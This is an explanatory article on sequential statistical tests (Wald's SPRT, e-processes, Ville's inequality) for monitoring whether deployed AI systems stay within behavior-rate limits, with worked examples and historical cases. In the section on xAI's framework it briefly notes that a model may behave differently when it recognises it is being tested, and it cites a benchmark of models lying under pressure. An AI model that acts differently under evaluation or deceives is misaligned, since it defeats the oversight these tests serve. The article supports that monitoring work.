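# Sequential hypothesis testing for ongoing compliance with AI behavior-rate limits

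## Behavior-rate limits and the problem of repeated checking

Sequential hypothesis testing is a set of statistical methods for deciding between two claims while the data are still arriving. In an ordinary test, an investigator chooses the number of observations beforehand and analyzes them once, after collecting them all. In a sequential test, the investigator checks the data as they arrive and stops as soon as a stopping rule, written down in advance, allows a decision. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed the central test in 1943 for American weapons testing, and sequential methods later became common in clinical trials.

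Sequential tests also suit the newer problem of enforcing numerical limits on AI behavior. A system in public use keeps producing observations, so anyone enforcing such a limit needs a rule for when the accumulated observations justify finding a breach.

### Why a rate, and what a limit on one contains

A language model generates text piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software around it usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely piece. The same question can therefore get a refusal one day and a full answer the next, even if the model hasn't changed. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reports that the makers of the AILuminate safety benchmark count this variability among the significant uncertainties in their testing. *Sequential Statistical Inference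 for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) describes a response as a draw from a distribution that depends on the prompt, the history before it, the model, the decoding rule and the rest of the deployment.

The sensible question about a prohibited behavior is how often it happens. One bad reply proves little more than that the rate is above zero. A clean run proves less than people tend to assume. A system that misbehaves once in 1,000 interactions on average has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 interactions without a lapse. A flat ban would be easier to enforce, since one confirmed instance would prove a violation, but with millions of conversations a day nearly every system would break it within hours, so the ban would not separate careful developers from careless ones.

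A behavior-rate limit is a rule that a specified behavior may occur in at most a stated fraction of a system's interactions. A usable limit specifies the behavior, the unit that an inspector counts, the fraction (written p0), and the period over which the count runs. The choice of unit can greatly change the measured rate. If an agent writes fifty replies per task and exactly one of them always shows the behavior, its rate is 2% by replies and 100% by tasks. The period matters because a yearly average can hide a month with a high rate. An observation is one unit that someone has judged as either showing the behavior or not.

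A low rate can still mean a lot of harm. If the limit is 1 violation per 1,000 conversations, a service with ten million conversations a day can produce ten thousand violations a day and remain within it.

### Does any such limit exist?

No known treaty, law or developer commitment in force in December 2026 caps the share of a deployed system's live interactions that may show a given behavior. Some existing rules and commitments are similar, but most lack something a test would need.

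The closest official equivalent to a behavior-rate limit is in a Chinese national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Providers must keep at least 90% of sampled outputs free of 31 listed risks, which range from incitement to subvert state power to invasion of privacy. To check this, an assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and counts the failures. On further samples of at least 300 questions each, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. These limits apply only to a prepared set of questions, and the standard doesn't specify a tolerable risk of a wrong verdict.

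xAI (2025) went further than other developers in setting numerical limits. Its December 2025 framework allowed deployment only if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries and had a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Both limits again apply to benchmark rates, and xAI warned in the same document that a system may behave differently when it can recognize a test.

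*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 critique of an earlier xAI framework with the same two thresholds, called them "near-meaningless" as evidence of safety. It also pointed out that xAI had excused a coding model's MASK results on the ground that few people would use the model as a general assistant, an exception that the written threshold did not contain. That complaint seems right whatever one thinks of MASK, because a limit does not constrain a company that can narrow the limit's scope afterwards. The dispute lapsed when xAI (2026) dropped both figures in the framework effective from 30 June 2026 and promised in general terms to keep systemic risks "acceptable".

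California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, lets developers design their own risk practices and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). New York and Illinois have similar frameworks.

The closest number to a behavior-rate limit comes from AILuminate, a voluntary benchmark run by the MLCommons consortium. Its top grade, "Excellent", is for systems with fewer than 0.1% violating responses, which MLCommons describes as a current ideal goal.

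Such numbers can carry legal weight even where no law sets them. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells AI documentation tools to hospitals, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In 2024 the Texas attorney general called the company's error figures "likely inaccurate." Pieces denied any wrongdoing and signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, as Healthcare Dive reported. The claim is hard to check because an auditor who found no severe errors would still have to read about 300,000 outputs to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence.

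For now, the question is how to design a test to go with a limit on live behavior, if a legislature, a treaty body or a company were to write one.

### Two ways of being wrong

Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000, as in the top AILuminate grade (p0 = 0.001), and an inspector suspects that a deployed system's rate is twice that. The null hypothesis, which the inspector must reject to find a breach, is that the rate is at or below 0.001. The inspector designs the test to detect an alternative rate of p1 = 0.002.

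Any test can make two kinds of error, which textbooks call type I and type II. The inspector may declare a breach by a system that complies; the largest allowed probability of this is the false-finding risk, alpha. Or the inspector may fail to declare a breach by a system running at p1; the probability of this is the missed-breach risk, beta. Here alpha is 1% and beta is 10%, though how strict alpha should be depends on what follows from a finding. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, set up the problem the same way, with the investigator choosing two values of some quantity, such as the percentage of cases with a given characteristic, and the acceptable risk of a wrong decision at each.

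A system with a rate of 0.0015 is over the limit, so a finding against it would be correct. But the inspector has committed to catching only systems at 0.002 or worse, and the fixed-sample test worked out below would find a system at 0.0015 in breach about 42% of the time. Every test of this kind has such a zone between p0 and p1, where a system breaks the limit but the test can't reliably detect it. The inspector can narrow the zone by collecting more observations, but no finite sample eliminates it. With the same two risks, moving p1 from 0.002 to 0.0015 raises the number of observations from about 17,000 to about 61,000, and moving it to 0.0011 raises it to more than 1.3 million.

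The Chinese standard sets a 10% limit on the failure rate but does not state the acceptable risks of wrongly failing or passing a model. Suppose an assessor uses the minimum of 1,000 questions and treats them as independent draws. A model with a true failure rate of 9%, which is within the limit, will still fail the assessment about 12% of the time, and one with a true rate of 11% will pass about 17% of the time. Those error rates may be acceptable, but no one has been required to say so.

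### The ordinary test

Once the four numbers are set, the textbook procedure is to fix a sample size n and a cutoff c before looking at any data. The inspector then collects n observations, counts the violations and declares a breach if there are c or more.

If the observations are independent and the system runs exactly at the limit, the count has mean np0 and standard deviation √(np0(1−p0)). For large n its distribution is close to the normal, or bell-shaped, curve. To keep false findings at 1%, the cutoff must lie 2.326 standard deviations above that mean. To keep missed breaches at 10%, the same cutoff must lie 1.282 standard deviations below the mean that the count would have at the alternative rate. Only one sample size satisfies both conditions:

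n = [ (2.326 × √(p0(1−p0)) + 1.282 × √(p1(1−p1))) / (p1 − p0) ]²

The two terms in the numerator are 0.0735 and 0.0573. Dividing their sum by the gap of 0.001 gives about 130.8, and squaring that gives a sample size of about 17,100. In a sample of that size, a system at the limit would produce 17 violations on average, and a system at the alternative rate would produce 34. The cutoff is 26.7, which in practice means 27 violations.

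The normal approximation makes the test look slightly better than it is, because counts of rare events are skewed. An exact calculation puts the false-finding risk at 1.6% with a cutoff of 27. Raising the cutoff to 28 brings that risk just under 1% but raises the missed-breach risk above 12%. Meeting both error limits takes about 18,600 observations and a cutoff of 30, though 17,000 is close enough for comparing methods.

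An inspector whose staff can review 500 interactions a week will need about eight months to review 17,000, even if none of them contains a violation. The inspector can stop early if violations reach 27, because the count can never go down and the result is already certain. Stopping there adds no risk of a false finding. A system that misbehaves once in 100 interactions would reach that point after about 2,700.

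But at 2,700 observations the limit allows for fewer than three violations, so 27 is far too many, and anyone watching the tally would have been convinced of a breach much earlier. The natural impulse is to check every week or every day whether there have been too many violations for the number of observations so far, rather than wait for 27.

### What goes wrong when the inspector looks again

The 1% is the probability that an unlucky count causes a false alarm in a single check. An inspector who checks repeatedly and declares a breach at the first bad count is more likely to raise a false alarm, because one unlucky count in any of the checks is enough.

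Medical statisticians worked through this in the 1960s. They already knew that repeated testing raised the chance of a false result, but not by how much. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe, in a paper of 1969, asked what the probability was of a "significant" result somewhere within the first 50 tests, and whether the inflation became noticeable only after a very large number of them. They calculated the answers for normal and exponential data and, exactly, for the yes-or-no data that a behavior-rate limit produces. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gave the now classical figures for a test with a nominal false-finding risk of 5%, repeated at evenly spaced points as the data build up:

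| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

The risk of a false finding rises quickly over the first few looks. Five looks at the 5% level nearly triple it, from 5% to 14%. Five independent tests at the same level, each using fresh data, would give at least one false finding 23% of the time. The risk is lower for successive looks because they share most of their observations, so their results tend to agree.

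Pocock's figures are for two-sided tests on normally distributed data, though he reported broadly similar results for other kinds of data and other patterns of looking. McPherson found a similar figure for ten looks, nearly 20%, in a 1974 article, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. A stricter nominal level does not remove the problem. By Pocock's calculations, ten looks at a level of 1.06% give an overall risk of 5%, so an inspector who applies a 1% test at ten reviews runs a risk of very roughly one in twenty.

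When violations are rare and checking is constant, the risk of a false alarm is especially high in the first few hundred observations. Suppose an inspector recomputes after every interaction and declares a breach whenever a count that high would have a probability of 1% or less at the limit. The inspector would then declare a breach after one violation within the first 10 interactions, two within 148, three within about 436, or four within about 820. Each of these results looks like strong evidence on its own. Yet a system running exactly at the limit will meet at least one of these four conditions about 3% of the time. That is three times the intended risk, with less than a twentieth of the planned sample collected.

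The last row of the table, where a false finding becomes *certain*, needs explaining. The standardized excess is the number of violations above the expected number, measured in standard deviations. For a system exactly at the limit, it fluctuates around zero forever, and at any one moment it has about a 1% chance of exceeding 2.326. The first 10,000 observations make up only 1% of a record of a million, so the excess at a million is nearly independent of the excess at 10,000. The same is true of the excess at a hundred million compared with that at a million. An endless record therefore provides endless nearly independent 1% chances, and the excess eventually exceeds 2.326. By the law of the iterated logarithm, its peaks grow without bound, roughly as the square root of 2 log log n, where n is the number of observations, so they eventually pass any fixed threshold. They grow so slowly that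 even a thousand looks raise the chance of a false finding only to 53%.

The certainty of an eventual false finding applies to a system whose true rate is exactly at the limit. If the true rate is well below the limit, the standardized excess drifts downward as the record lengthens, so most of the risk comes from the early checks. But a guarantee about false findings must cover every compliant system, including one exactly at the limit.

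Investigators often look at results early despite these problems. When Pocock and colleagues surveyed 40 cancer trials in the 1970s, investigators in 33 of them had analyzed results while the trial was still running, and 22 of the 38 who answered a further question had no stopping rule. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020), a survey for the US Defense Department, still lists unadjusted repeated looks among the most frequent difficulties in practice. Overseers of AI systems will face a stronger temptation, because new log data arrive every minute and a dashboard can redo the test each time. Xie makes a similar point about repeated prompting and selective use of outputs, and recommends guarantees that hold no matter when testing stops. Forbidding inspectors to look would be unrealistic, and perverse if the system is doing harm, so it is better to use a test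 whose stated risks of error already account for repeated looks.

The search for such a test began during the Second World War, when Captain Garret Schuyler of the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance complained about wasted ammunition to W. Allen Wallis, who directed the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Schuyler said that a seasoned officer could often see within a few hundred rounds how a trial of thousands would end. The question was whether a rule for stopping early could be fixed in advance. Wallis and the economist Milton Friedman made some progress in 1943, decided that the mathematics might be beyond them, and took the problem to Wald. By Wallis's account, quoted in *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), Wald was unenthusiastic. He telephoned the next day to say that the idea made sense but that he expected such tests to be less powerful than existing ones. A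 day later he called again to say that they were more powerful and that he knew how to construct them. The result was the sequential probability ratio test. According to Wojton and colleagues, the National Defense Research Committee thought it useful enough to keep from the enemy. Wald published it in 1945.

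## The sequential probability ratio test

Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) compares the hypothesis that the behavior occurs at the limit p0 with the hypothesis that it occurs at an alternative rate p1. Before testing begins, the inspector sets an upper and a lower boundary for the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the whole record is at p1 than at p0. The inspector recalculates this ratio after each observation. If it reaches the upper boundary, the inspector declares a breach. If it falls to the lower boundary, the test ends without a finding of breach. Otherwise, the inspector takes another observation.

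### Adding up the evidence

Each violation multiplies the likelihood ratio by p1/p0, and each clean observation multiplies it by (1−p1)/(1−p0), which is slightly less than 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the ratio, called the log-evidence, starts at zero. Each violation adds ln(p1/p0), and each clean observation adds ln((1−p1)/(1−p0)), a small negative number. On this scale, the upper boundary is ln((1−beta)/alpha) and the lower boundary is ln(beta/(1−alpha)).

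With a limit of 1 in 1,000 and a suspected rate of 2 in 1,000, each violation adds 0.693 to the log-likelihood ratio and each clean observation subtracts about 0.0010, so one violation offsets about 692 clean observations. With a false-finding risk of 1% and a missed-breach risk of 10%, the upper boundary is ln 90 (+4.50) and the lower boundary is ln 0.101 (−2.29). The upper boundary is further from zero because the inspector accepts a higher risk of missing a breach than of making a false finding.

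An invented record shows the arithmetic at work:

| Observations so far | Violations so far | Log-evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0 | −0.90 | 0.41 |
| 901 | 1 | −0.21 | 0.81 |
| 2,599 | 2 | −1.21 | 0.30 |
| 2,600 | 3 | −0.52 | 0.59 |
| 4,000 | 7 | +0.85 | 2.3 |
| 5,000 | 10 | +1.93 | 6.9 |
| 6,000 | 13 | +3.01 | 20 |
| 6,579 | 15 | +3.82 | 46 |
| 6,580 | 16 | +4.52 | 92 |

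Just before the third violation, the log-evidence is more than halfway to the lower boundary, and a few hundred more observations without a violation would not have been unusual. Violations then occur at a rate of more than three per 1,000. The sixteenth takes the log-evidence past +4.50, and the inspector declares a breach at observation 6,580. A system at the limit would have produced six or seven violations by then. Under the fixed-sample test, the inspector could not declare a breach until the twenty-seventh violation.

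Staff can apply an equivalent rule by counting violations instead of calculating logarithms. The inspector declares a breach when the number of violations reaches 6.5 plus 1.44 for every 1,000 observations. That means seven violations within about the first 360 observations, ten within about 2,440, or twenty within about 9,370. By contrast, under the naive rule of repeating a 1% test after every interaction, the inspector could declare a breach after a single early violation. The test can reach the lower boundary after 2,290 observations at the earliest, and only if there are no violations.

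The inspector can update the total after each batch of observations instead of after every one, because a whole batch can be treated as one large observation. For example, someone who reviews 500 conversations a week can update the total each Friday. The bounds on the error risks still hold, but a finding may come a few days late.

### Why the boundaries limit the errors

The derivation is short, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives it in two lines. Call the upper boundary on the likelihood ratio B and the lower one A. Imagine a list of every possible record on which the test would end in a finding of breach. Each record on the list is at least B times more probable at p1 than at p0, because that is the condition for stopping there. Now add up the probabilities over the whole list. At p1 the total is the chance of catching a system that runs at p1, which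 is 1−beta. At p0 the total is the false-finding risk, alpha. So 1−beta is at least B times alpha, or

alpha ≤ (1−beta)/B

The same argument for records that end at the lower boundary gives

beta ≤ A(1−alpha)

If the likelihood ratio always landed exactly on a boundary, both inequalities would be equalities. Solving them gives B = (1−beta)/alpha and A = beta/(1−alpha), the boundaries above. Checking the data repeatedly does not invalidate the error bounds because the list already includes every record on which any look would have produced a finding.

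The likelihood ratio rarely lands exactly on the upper boundary, though. Each violation doubles it, so at a finding of breach it lies between 90 and 180. In the invented record, it jumped from 46 to 92. Statisticians call the excess over the boundary "overshoot". Downward steps are tiny, so the ratio barely overshoots the lower boundary. The test is therefore slightly stricter than its nominal error rates imply. With a standard correction for overshoot, the true risk of a false finding in this example is about 0.8%, and the risk of a missed breach is 10.0%.

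Statisticians differ in how much weight they give this. Lauritzen (2004), in the Oxford lecture slides *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, called Wald's boundaries a very good approximation. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, object that the boundaries guarantee only that the two risks add up to no more than alpha plus beta. The false-finding risk alone could be as high as alpha/(1−beta), which is 1.1% here. Lauritzen's description fits well for rare violations and a doubled rate. But a company accused of a breach will care about the false-finding risk by itself, and its lawyers will ask whether 1% is a guarantee or an estimate.

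The inspector can guarantee that each risk stays at or below its stated level by using a conservative version of the test, described by Fischer and Ramdas, with boundaries at 1/alpha and beta. On the log scale they are +4.61 and −2.30. For a system at twice the limit, this version needs about 240 more observations on average, which adds about half a week of reviewing to a test of about twenty weeks. That seems a small delay for an enforcement body to accept. Fischer and Ramdas also show how to avoid some of the extra observations by enlarging each step of the likelihood ratio as far as possible without letting the ratio pass the boundary.

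### Systems below the limit

The calculation so far covers a system running exactly at 1 in 1,000, but the guarantee also holds for every lower rate in the null hypothesis. A lower rate amounts to taking a record from a system at the limit and changing some of its violations into clean observations. This leaves the log-evidence the same or lower at every point, so if the altered record reaches the upper boundary before the lower one, the original must have done so at the same moment or earlier. A system below the limit therefore never has a higher risk of a false finding than one exactly at it.

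In practice its risk of a false finding is far lower, and at half the limit it is below 1 in 100,000. Similarly, the further a system's true rate is above p1, the less likely the test is to miss it. The table gives Wald's approximations, which ignore overshoot, for a range of true rates.

| True rate per 1,000 | Chance of a finding of breach | Average number of observations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | under 0.001% | 3,500 |
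| 1 (the limit) | 1% | 7,200 |
| 1.5 | 43% | 15,100 |
| 2 (the alternative rate) | 90% | 9,900 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 4,100 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 760 |

### How long the test takes

The averages at p0 and p1 come from Wald's identity, under which the average log-evidence at the end of the test equals the average number of observations times the average change per observation.

For a system at twice the limit, the average change per observation is 0.002 × 0.693 − 0.998 × 0.0010015, or +0.000387. The test ends near +4.50 nine times in ten and near −2.29 one time in ten, so the average final value is about 3.82. Dividing 3.82 by 0.000387 shows that the test takes about 9,900 observations on average. For a system at the limit, the average change is −0.000307 and the average final value is −2.22, so the test takes about 7,200 observations on average.

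The SPRT needs 42% fewer reviews on average than the fixed test's 17,000 if the system is at twice the limit, and 58% fewer if it is at the limit. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics puts the saving at half or more in many cases. Overshoot reduces the saving slightly, because the log-evidence has to climb further than +4.50 on average, and allowing for it raises the average at twice the limit from 9,900 reviews to about 10,400. At 500 reviews a week, the fixed test takes eight months, while the SPRT takes an average of about five months if the system is at twice the limit and a little over three if it is at the limit.

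The SPRT improves most on the fixed test when a system far exceeds the limit. It catches a system that misbehaves once in 100 interactions after about 800 observations, compared with about 2,700 for the fixed test.

The test needs so many observations almost entirely because violations are rare. If an inspector wanted to tell a 7% failure rate from a 14% one, with the same two risks, testing a system at the higher rate would take only about 130 observations on average. A typical decision would still rest on about the same number of violations, 18 compared with 20. If a legislature lowers a limit tenfold, testing should therefore require about ten times as many observations.

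### The optimality theorem

Wald conjectured early on that no test could do better than the SPRT. *Testing randomness* (2019) recounts that his first argument for its efficiency ignored overshoot. He and his colleague Jacob Wolfowitz gave the full proof in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948). They proved that if another test's false-finding risk at p0 and missed-breach risk at p1 are no larger than the SPRT's, that test needs at least as many observations on average, whether the true rate is p0 or p1.

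The second half of that sentence is the surprising part. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, calls the property "unexpectedly strong", because one might have expected a trade-off. The theorem shows that, for a given pair of error risks, a test designer cannot catch offenders faster by spending longer on compliant systems.

The proof assigns a small loss to each observation and a large loss to each kind of wrong decision, and it assumes the inspector starts with some prior odds that the system is at p1. The observations change those odds only through the likelihood ratio. Another observation lowers the expected total loss only while the odds are in a middle range. That range stays the same however long the test has run, because past losses can't be changed and the expected future loss depends only on the current odds. The rule that minimizes expected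 loss therefore stops the test when the likelihood ratio reaches either of two fixed boundaries. Wald and Wolfowitz showed that for any SPRT one can find losses and prior odds that make it the minimizing rule, and the theorem follows.

The theorem compares tests that have the SPRT's actual error risks, which in this example are 0.8% and 10.0%. An inspector willing to accept a 1% risk instead of 0.8% could lower the upper boundary slightly and finish sooner, so the test with Wald's approximate boundaries is not quite optimal for its nominal risks.

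The more serious limit is that the theorem covers only p0 and p1, and a real system's rate will almost never equal either. When the rate is between them, the evidence may not clearly favor either one. At 1.44 violations per 1,000, gains and losses in the log-evidence balance on average, so it wanders until it reaches a boundary by chance. In the running example, the average length peaks near 1.5 per 1,000 at about 15,000 observations, or 16,000 with overshoot, which is still slightly fewer than the fixed-sample test needs. But if the inspector sets both error risks at a stricter 0.1%, the SPRT needs about 69,000 observations on average in the middle of the range, while the fixed-sample test needs about 56,000.

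These are averages, and the SPRT has no maximum length. The MIT notes prove that the chance of its lasting beyond n observations shrinks geometrically as n grows, so the test is certain to end eventually, but it may need more observations than are available. In the running example, roughly a tenth of tests on a system at twice the limit would still be undecided after 17,000 observations, as would roughly a third of tests on a system at 1.5 per 1,000.

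The simplest remedy is to cap the test's length. If the inspector stops at 17,000 and treats an undecided test as no finding, the false-finding risk can't rise, because the cap only removes chances to declare a breach. But the missed-breach risk could nearly double. The statistician Gary Lorden developed a more refined remedy. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, he was answering a question from Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss, who wanted the test with the smallest *worst-case* average length over all possible rates.

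Lorden's design uses a third rate between p0 and p1 and runs two tests at once. One measures the evidence for the middle rate over p0, and the other measures the evidence for the middle rate over p1. If the first test finishes before the second, the inspector rejects p0 and declares a breach. If the second finishes before the first, the inspector rejects p1 and makes no finding. The two boundaries converge as observations accumulate, so the test must end. With a middle rate of 1.41 per 1,000 and conservative boundaries, every run in the example would end within about 40,000 observations. An inspector who expects many systems to sit slightly above the limit has good reason to prefer this design, although it is somewhat slower for systems at exactly p0 or p1.

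### When "accepted" cannot be final

In the textbook version of Wald's test, reaching the lower boundary means accepting the null hypothesis. This suited the test's original purpose, wartime inspection, because an inspector could accept a batch of shells and move on to the next, knowing the accepted shells wouldn't change.

A deployed AI system keeps producing conversations after the test ends, and its operator must still keep it within the limit. A log-evidence of −2.29 means only that the record so far is about ten times more probable at the limit than at twice the limit. It doesn't show that the system will comply next month, or even that it has complied so far, since a system with a rate of 1.5 per 1,000 is in breach but will reach the lower boundary more than half the time.

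Stopping for good would therefore be a mistake, and the operator would know that nobody was watching any more. The obvious alternative is to reset the log-evidence to zero and begin a new test. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system*, a study of risk-adjusted hospital monitoring, similarly reset its running total to zero at the end of each calendar or fiscal year, with a false-finding risk of 5% and a missed-breach risk of 10%. The reset was meant to make the results comparable with an existing yearly standard, and the paper notes that the method could have kept accumulating data.

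Each restart brings a new chance of error, however, so the problem of repeated looks returns in a slower form. With a 5% false-alarm risk each year, a hospital with ordinary results could face up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. In the running example, the 1% risk applies to each test of a system at the limit. Ten successive tests carry a combined false-finding risk of just under 10%, and with endless restarts a false finding becomes certain. A regulator that quotes the 1% as the operator's lifetime risk is therefore misleading people.

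The inspector can ignore the lower boundary and keep adding to the same total, but a long compliant stretch lowers the total, and a later lapse must first reverse that drop. Fischer and Ramdas describe this version of the test, which sets the missed-breach risk to zero and the upper boundary to 1/alpha. The inspector can then only declare a breach or carry on, but the risk of a false finding stays at or below 1% over the whole life of the record. The operator never receives a certificate of compliance, which seems right for a duty that never ends.

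The lower boundary can still guide how inspectors divide their effort, without requiring them to call any system compliant. An inspector with twenty systems and a small staff might review fewer conversations from the systems that have reached the boundary and more from the rest.

### Shipman and Bristol

The best-known use of the SPRT to monitor people's conduct rather than the quality of goods is a retrospective study of two British medical scandals. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered patients, mostly older women, for over two decades until his arrest in 1998. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many children died after heart surgery in the 1980s and 1990s. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) examined when a running test could have raised an alarm in each case. They used data on Shipman's patients aged 65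 and over from 1979 to 1997, and on infants under one year who had heart surgery at Bristol from 1984 to 1995. They also studied a third case, a team of heart surgeons in London who operated on adults.

The arithmetic for Shipman is much like that for an AI system. In a test for a doubling of mortality, each death adds 0.693 to the log-evidence, and each death expected of an ordinary doctor subtracts 1. In the AI example, a clean observation subtracts 0.0010 because that is almost exactly the expected number of violations per observation at the limit. With both error risks set at one in a million, the upper boundary is +13.8. The record of Shipman's older female patients who died at home or in his practice crosses even that boundary in 1985.

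Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that the alarm would have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and whom they compared Shipman with. Any test whose expected rate is itself an estimate is sensitive to such choices. A legal limit on AI behavior has an advantage here because it sets p0 directly.

Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) wrote in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that Shipman was detectable at the end of 1985 "only theoretically", because nobody then had data on the death rates of individual family doctors. The public inquiry later confirmed 215 victims. The 65th was a woman he killed in January 1986, weeks after the test could have raised its alarm.

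At Bristol the alarm could have come after the publication of the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register, a voluntary national register of surgeons' own returns. *An initial synthesis of statistical sources* (Spiegelhalter, 1999), an earlier report to the public inquiry, compared open-heart operations on children at Bristol with those at eleven other English centers. In hospital records from 1991 to March 1995, 14% of the Bristol patients died, against an age-adjusted 7% elsewhere. Spiegelhalter estimated that the 62 deaths at Bristol were about 34 more than a typical center would have had. He warned that the data were not ideal and that the figures could not establish a cause.

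Of the three records that Spiegelhalter and colleagues tested, the London surgeons' raised no alarm, showing no significant deviation from expected performance. But one such record is weak evidence about false alarms, and they already knew the outcomes of the other two cases when they chose what they called "reasonable boundaries". An inspector of AI systems has to choose p0, p1 and the two risks before knowing which system exceeds its limit.

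## Tests that stay valid whenever they are stopped

When an inspector drops the lower boundary of Wald's test, the false-finding risk stays at or below 1% over the whole life of the record. The same guarantee holds for a much larger family of tests, which statisticians call anytime-valid. These tests keep their stated false-finding risk no matter how often anyone checks the data or why they stop, so the inspector doesn't need to plan when to stop.

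In the textbook *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2024) aim for tests that allow for early looks at the data, even when no one knows how many there were. That would help an enforcement body, because an operator could not overturn a finding by showing that the inspector had checked the tally every hour.

### Betting against compliance

The theory is easiest to follow as a betting game. The inspector starts with 1 unit of play money and, before each observation, splits all the money they have between a bet on a violation and a bet on a clean result. The odds would be fair for a system running exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000. Each unit bet on a violation returns 1,000 units if one occurs, and each unit bet on a clean result returns 1/0.999, or about 1.001, units if there is no violation. Because the inspector is betting against compliance, they always put at least a thousandth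 of their money on a violation.

If the violation rate is exactly at the limit, every way of dividing the money breaks even on average, and if the rate is below the limit, betting extra on a violation loses money on average. So under the null hypothesis no strategy makes money on average, and a large profit is evidence that violations are more common than the limit allows.

An e-process is a running total that is never negative and whose expected value under the null never exceeds 1, no matter when one stops. This is a stronger requirement than an average of at most 1 at each fixed moment. For example, suppose a number equals 10 at one of ten moments, chosen at random, and 0 at the other nine. Its average at each moment is 1, but anyone who waits for the 10 and then stops will always have 10, so the number is not an e-process.

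An inspector who suspects a rate of 2 in 1,000 would put 0.2% of the money on a violation and 99.8% on a clean result. A violation then doubles the money, and a clean result multiplies it by 0.998/0.999. The likelihood ratio in the SPRT is multiplied by the same factors, so it equals the inspector's money in this game.

The inspector puts only a little on a violation to avoid losing everything. If the rate really is 2 in 1,000, staking all the money on a violation would double it on average, but the first clean observation would wipe it out for good. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) calls this "betting the farm". The usual goal is instead to maximize the average *logarithm* of the money, a criterion that John Kelly popularized in 1956. The best split by that criterion matches the true probabilities, so if the inspector has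 guessed p1 correctly, the likelihood ratio grows faster than the money would under any other split.

### Ville's inequality

In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved that, under the null, an e-process has a probability of at most alpha of ever reaching 1/alpha. This result is now called Ville's inequality. The rule is therefore to declare a breach when the e-process reaches 1/alpha, which is 100 in the running example, or 4.61 on the log scale.

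Suppose the inspector stops on reaching 100. With compliant systems, the inspector's average final amount of money can't exceed 1, and no run can end below zero. If more than 1% of these runs reached 100, they alone would push the average above 1.

The inspector declares a breach when the number of violations reaches 6.6 plus 1.44 for every 1,000 observations, barely more than Wald's boundary requires. In the invented record of 16 violations in 6,580 observations, the likelihood ratio was 92. That was enough to find a breach under Wald's rule, but under this test the inspector would have to keep observing and would declare a breach if one more violation occurred soon afterwards.

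If the value reaches 100 and later falls back to 60, the finding stands, because the 1% is the probability of *ever* reaching 100. The inspector shouldn't describe the old peak as the current strength of the evidence, though, because the highest value so far is not itself an e-process. The reciprocal of the peak is a p-value, which is more familiar to courts and journals, and it remains valid under continuous checking. A peak of 50 gives a p-value of 2%.

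### Why independence is not required

The ordinary fixed-sample calculation treats observations as independent draws at a constant rate. The betting argument needs less. Let q be the probability that the next observation is a violation, given everything that has happened so far. The average factor by which the next observation multiplies the likelihood ratio is

q × p1/p0 + (1−q) × (1−p1)/(1−p0) = 1 + (q−p0)(p1−p0) / (p0(1−p0)) ≤ 1 whenever q ≤ p0

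If every factor averages at most 1 given the past, the running product is an e-process, and Ville's inequality applies.

The proof requires each observation's probability of being a violation, given the past, to stay at or below the limit. Within that cap, the rate can vary with the time of day or the mix of users, and even respond to earlier results. This requirement is stricter than a cap on the long-run average, because a system whose violations come in bursts can exceed the limit during a burst while its average stays below it.

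### Replacing the fixed alternative rate

So far the inspector has bet on one alternative rate, 2 per 1,000. That works badly for a system only slightly over the limit. If the true rate is 1.2 per 1,000, the bet loses money in the long run, and the inspector has less than a 10% chance of ever finding the system in breach.

One remedy is to split the starting money among several alternative rates, run each bet separately, and add up the results. The total is still an e-process if the inspector fixes the shares beforehand. Splitting the money equally between two rates lowers the log-evidence by at most ln 2, or 0.69, compared with betting it all on the better rate. If the better rate is 2 per 1,000 and is also the true rate, the inspector makes up this loss in about 1,800 observations.

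The other remedy is to replace p1 with an estimate of the rate, which the inspector recalculates from the earlier observations before each new one. The one-line proof still works, because it only requires the inspector to choose a p1 at or above p0 before seeing the result. According to Ramdas and colleagues, Wald suggested the idea in passing, and Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund analyzed it in 1974.

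The raw frequency of violations is a dangerous estimate because it is 100% if the first observation is a violation. The inspector would then stake everything on a second violation and probably lose it all. A smoothed estimate avoids this. For example, the inspector could add 2 to the count of violations and 1,000 to the count of observations, and use p0 whenever the result is below p0. The first estimate is then 2 per 1,000, and a single early violation raises it only to about 3 per 1,000.

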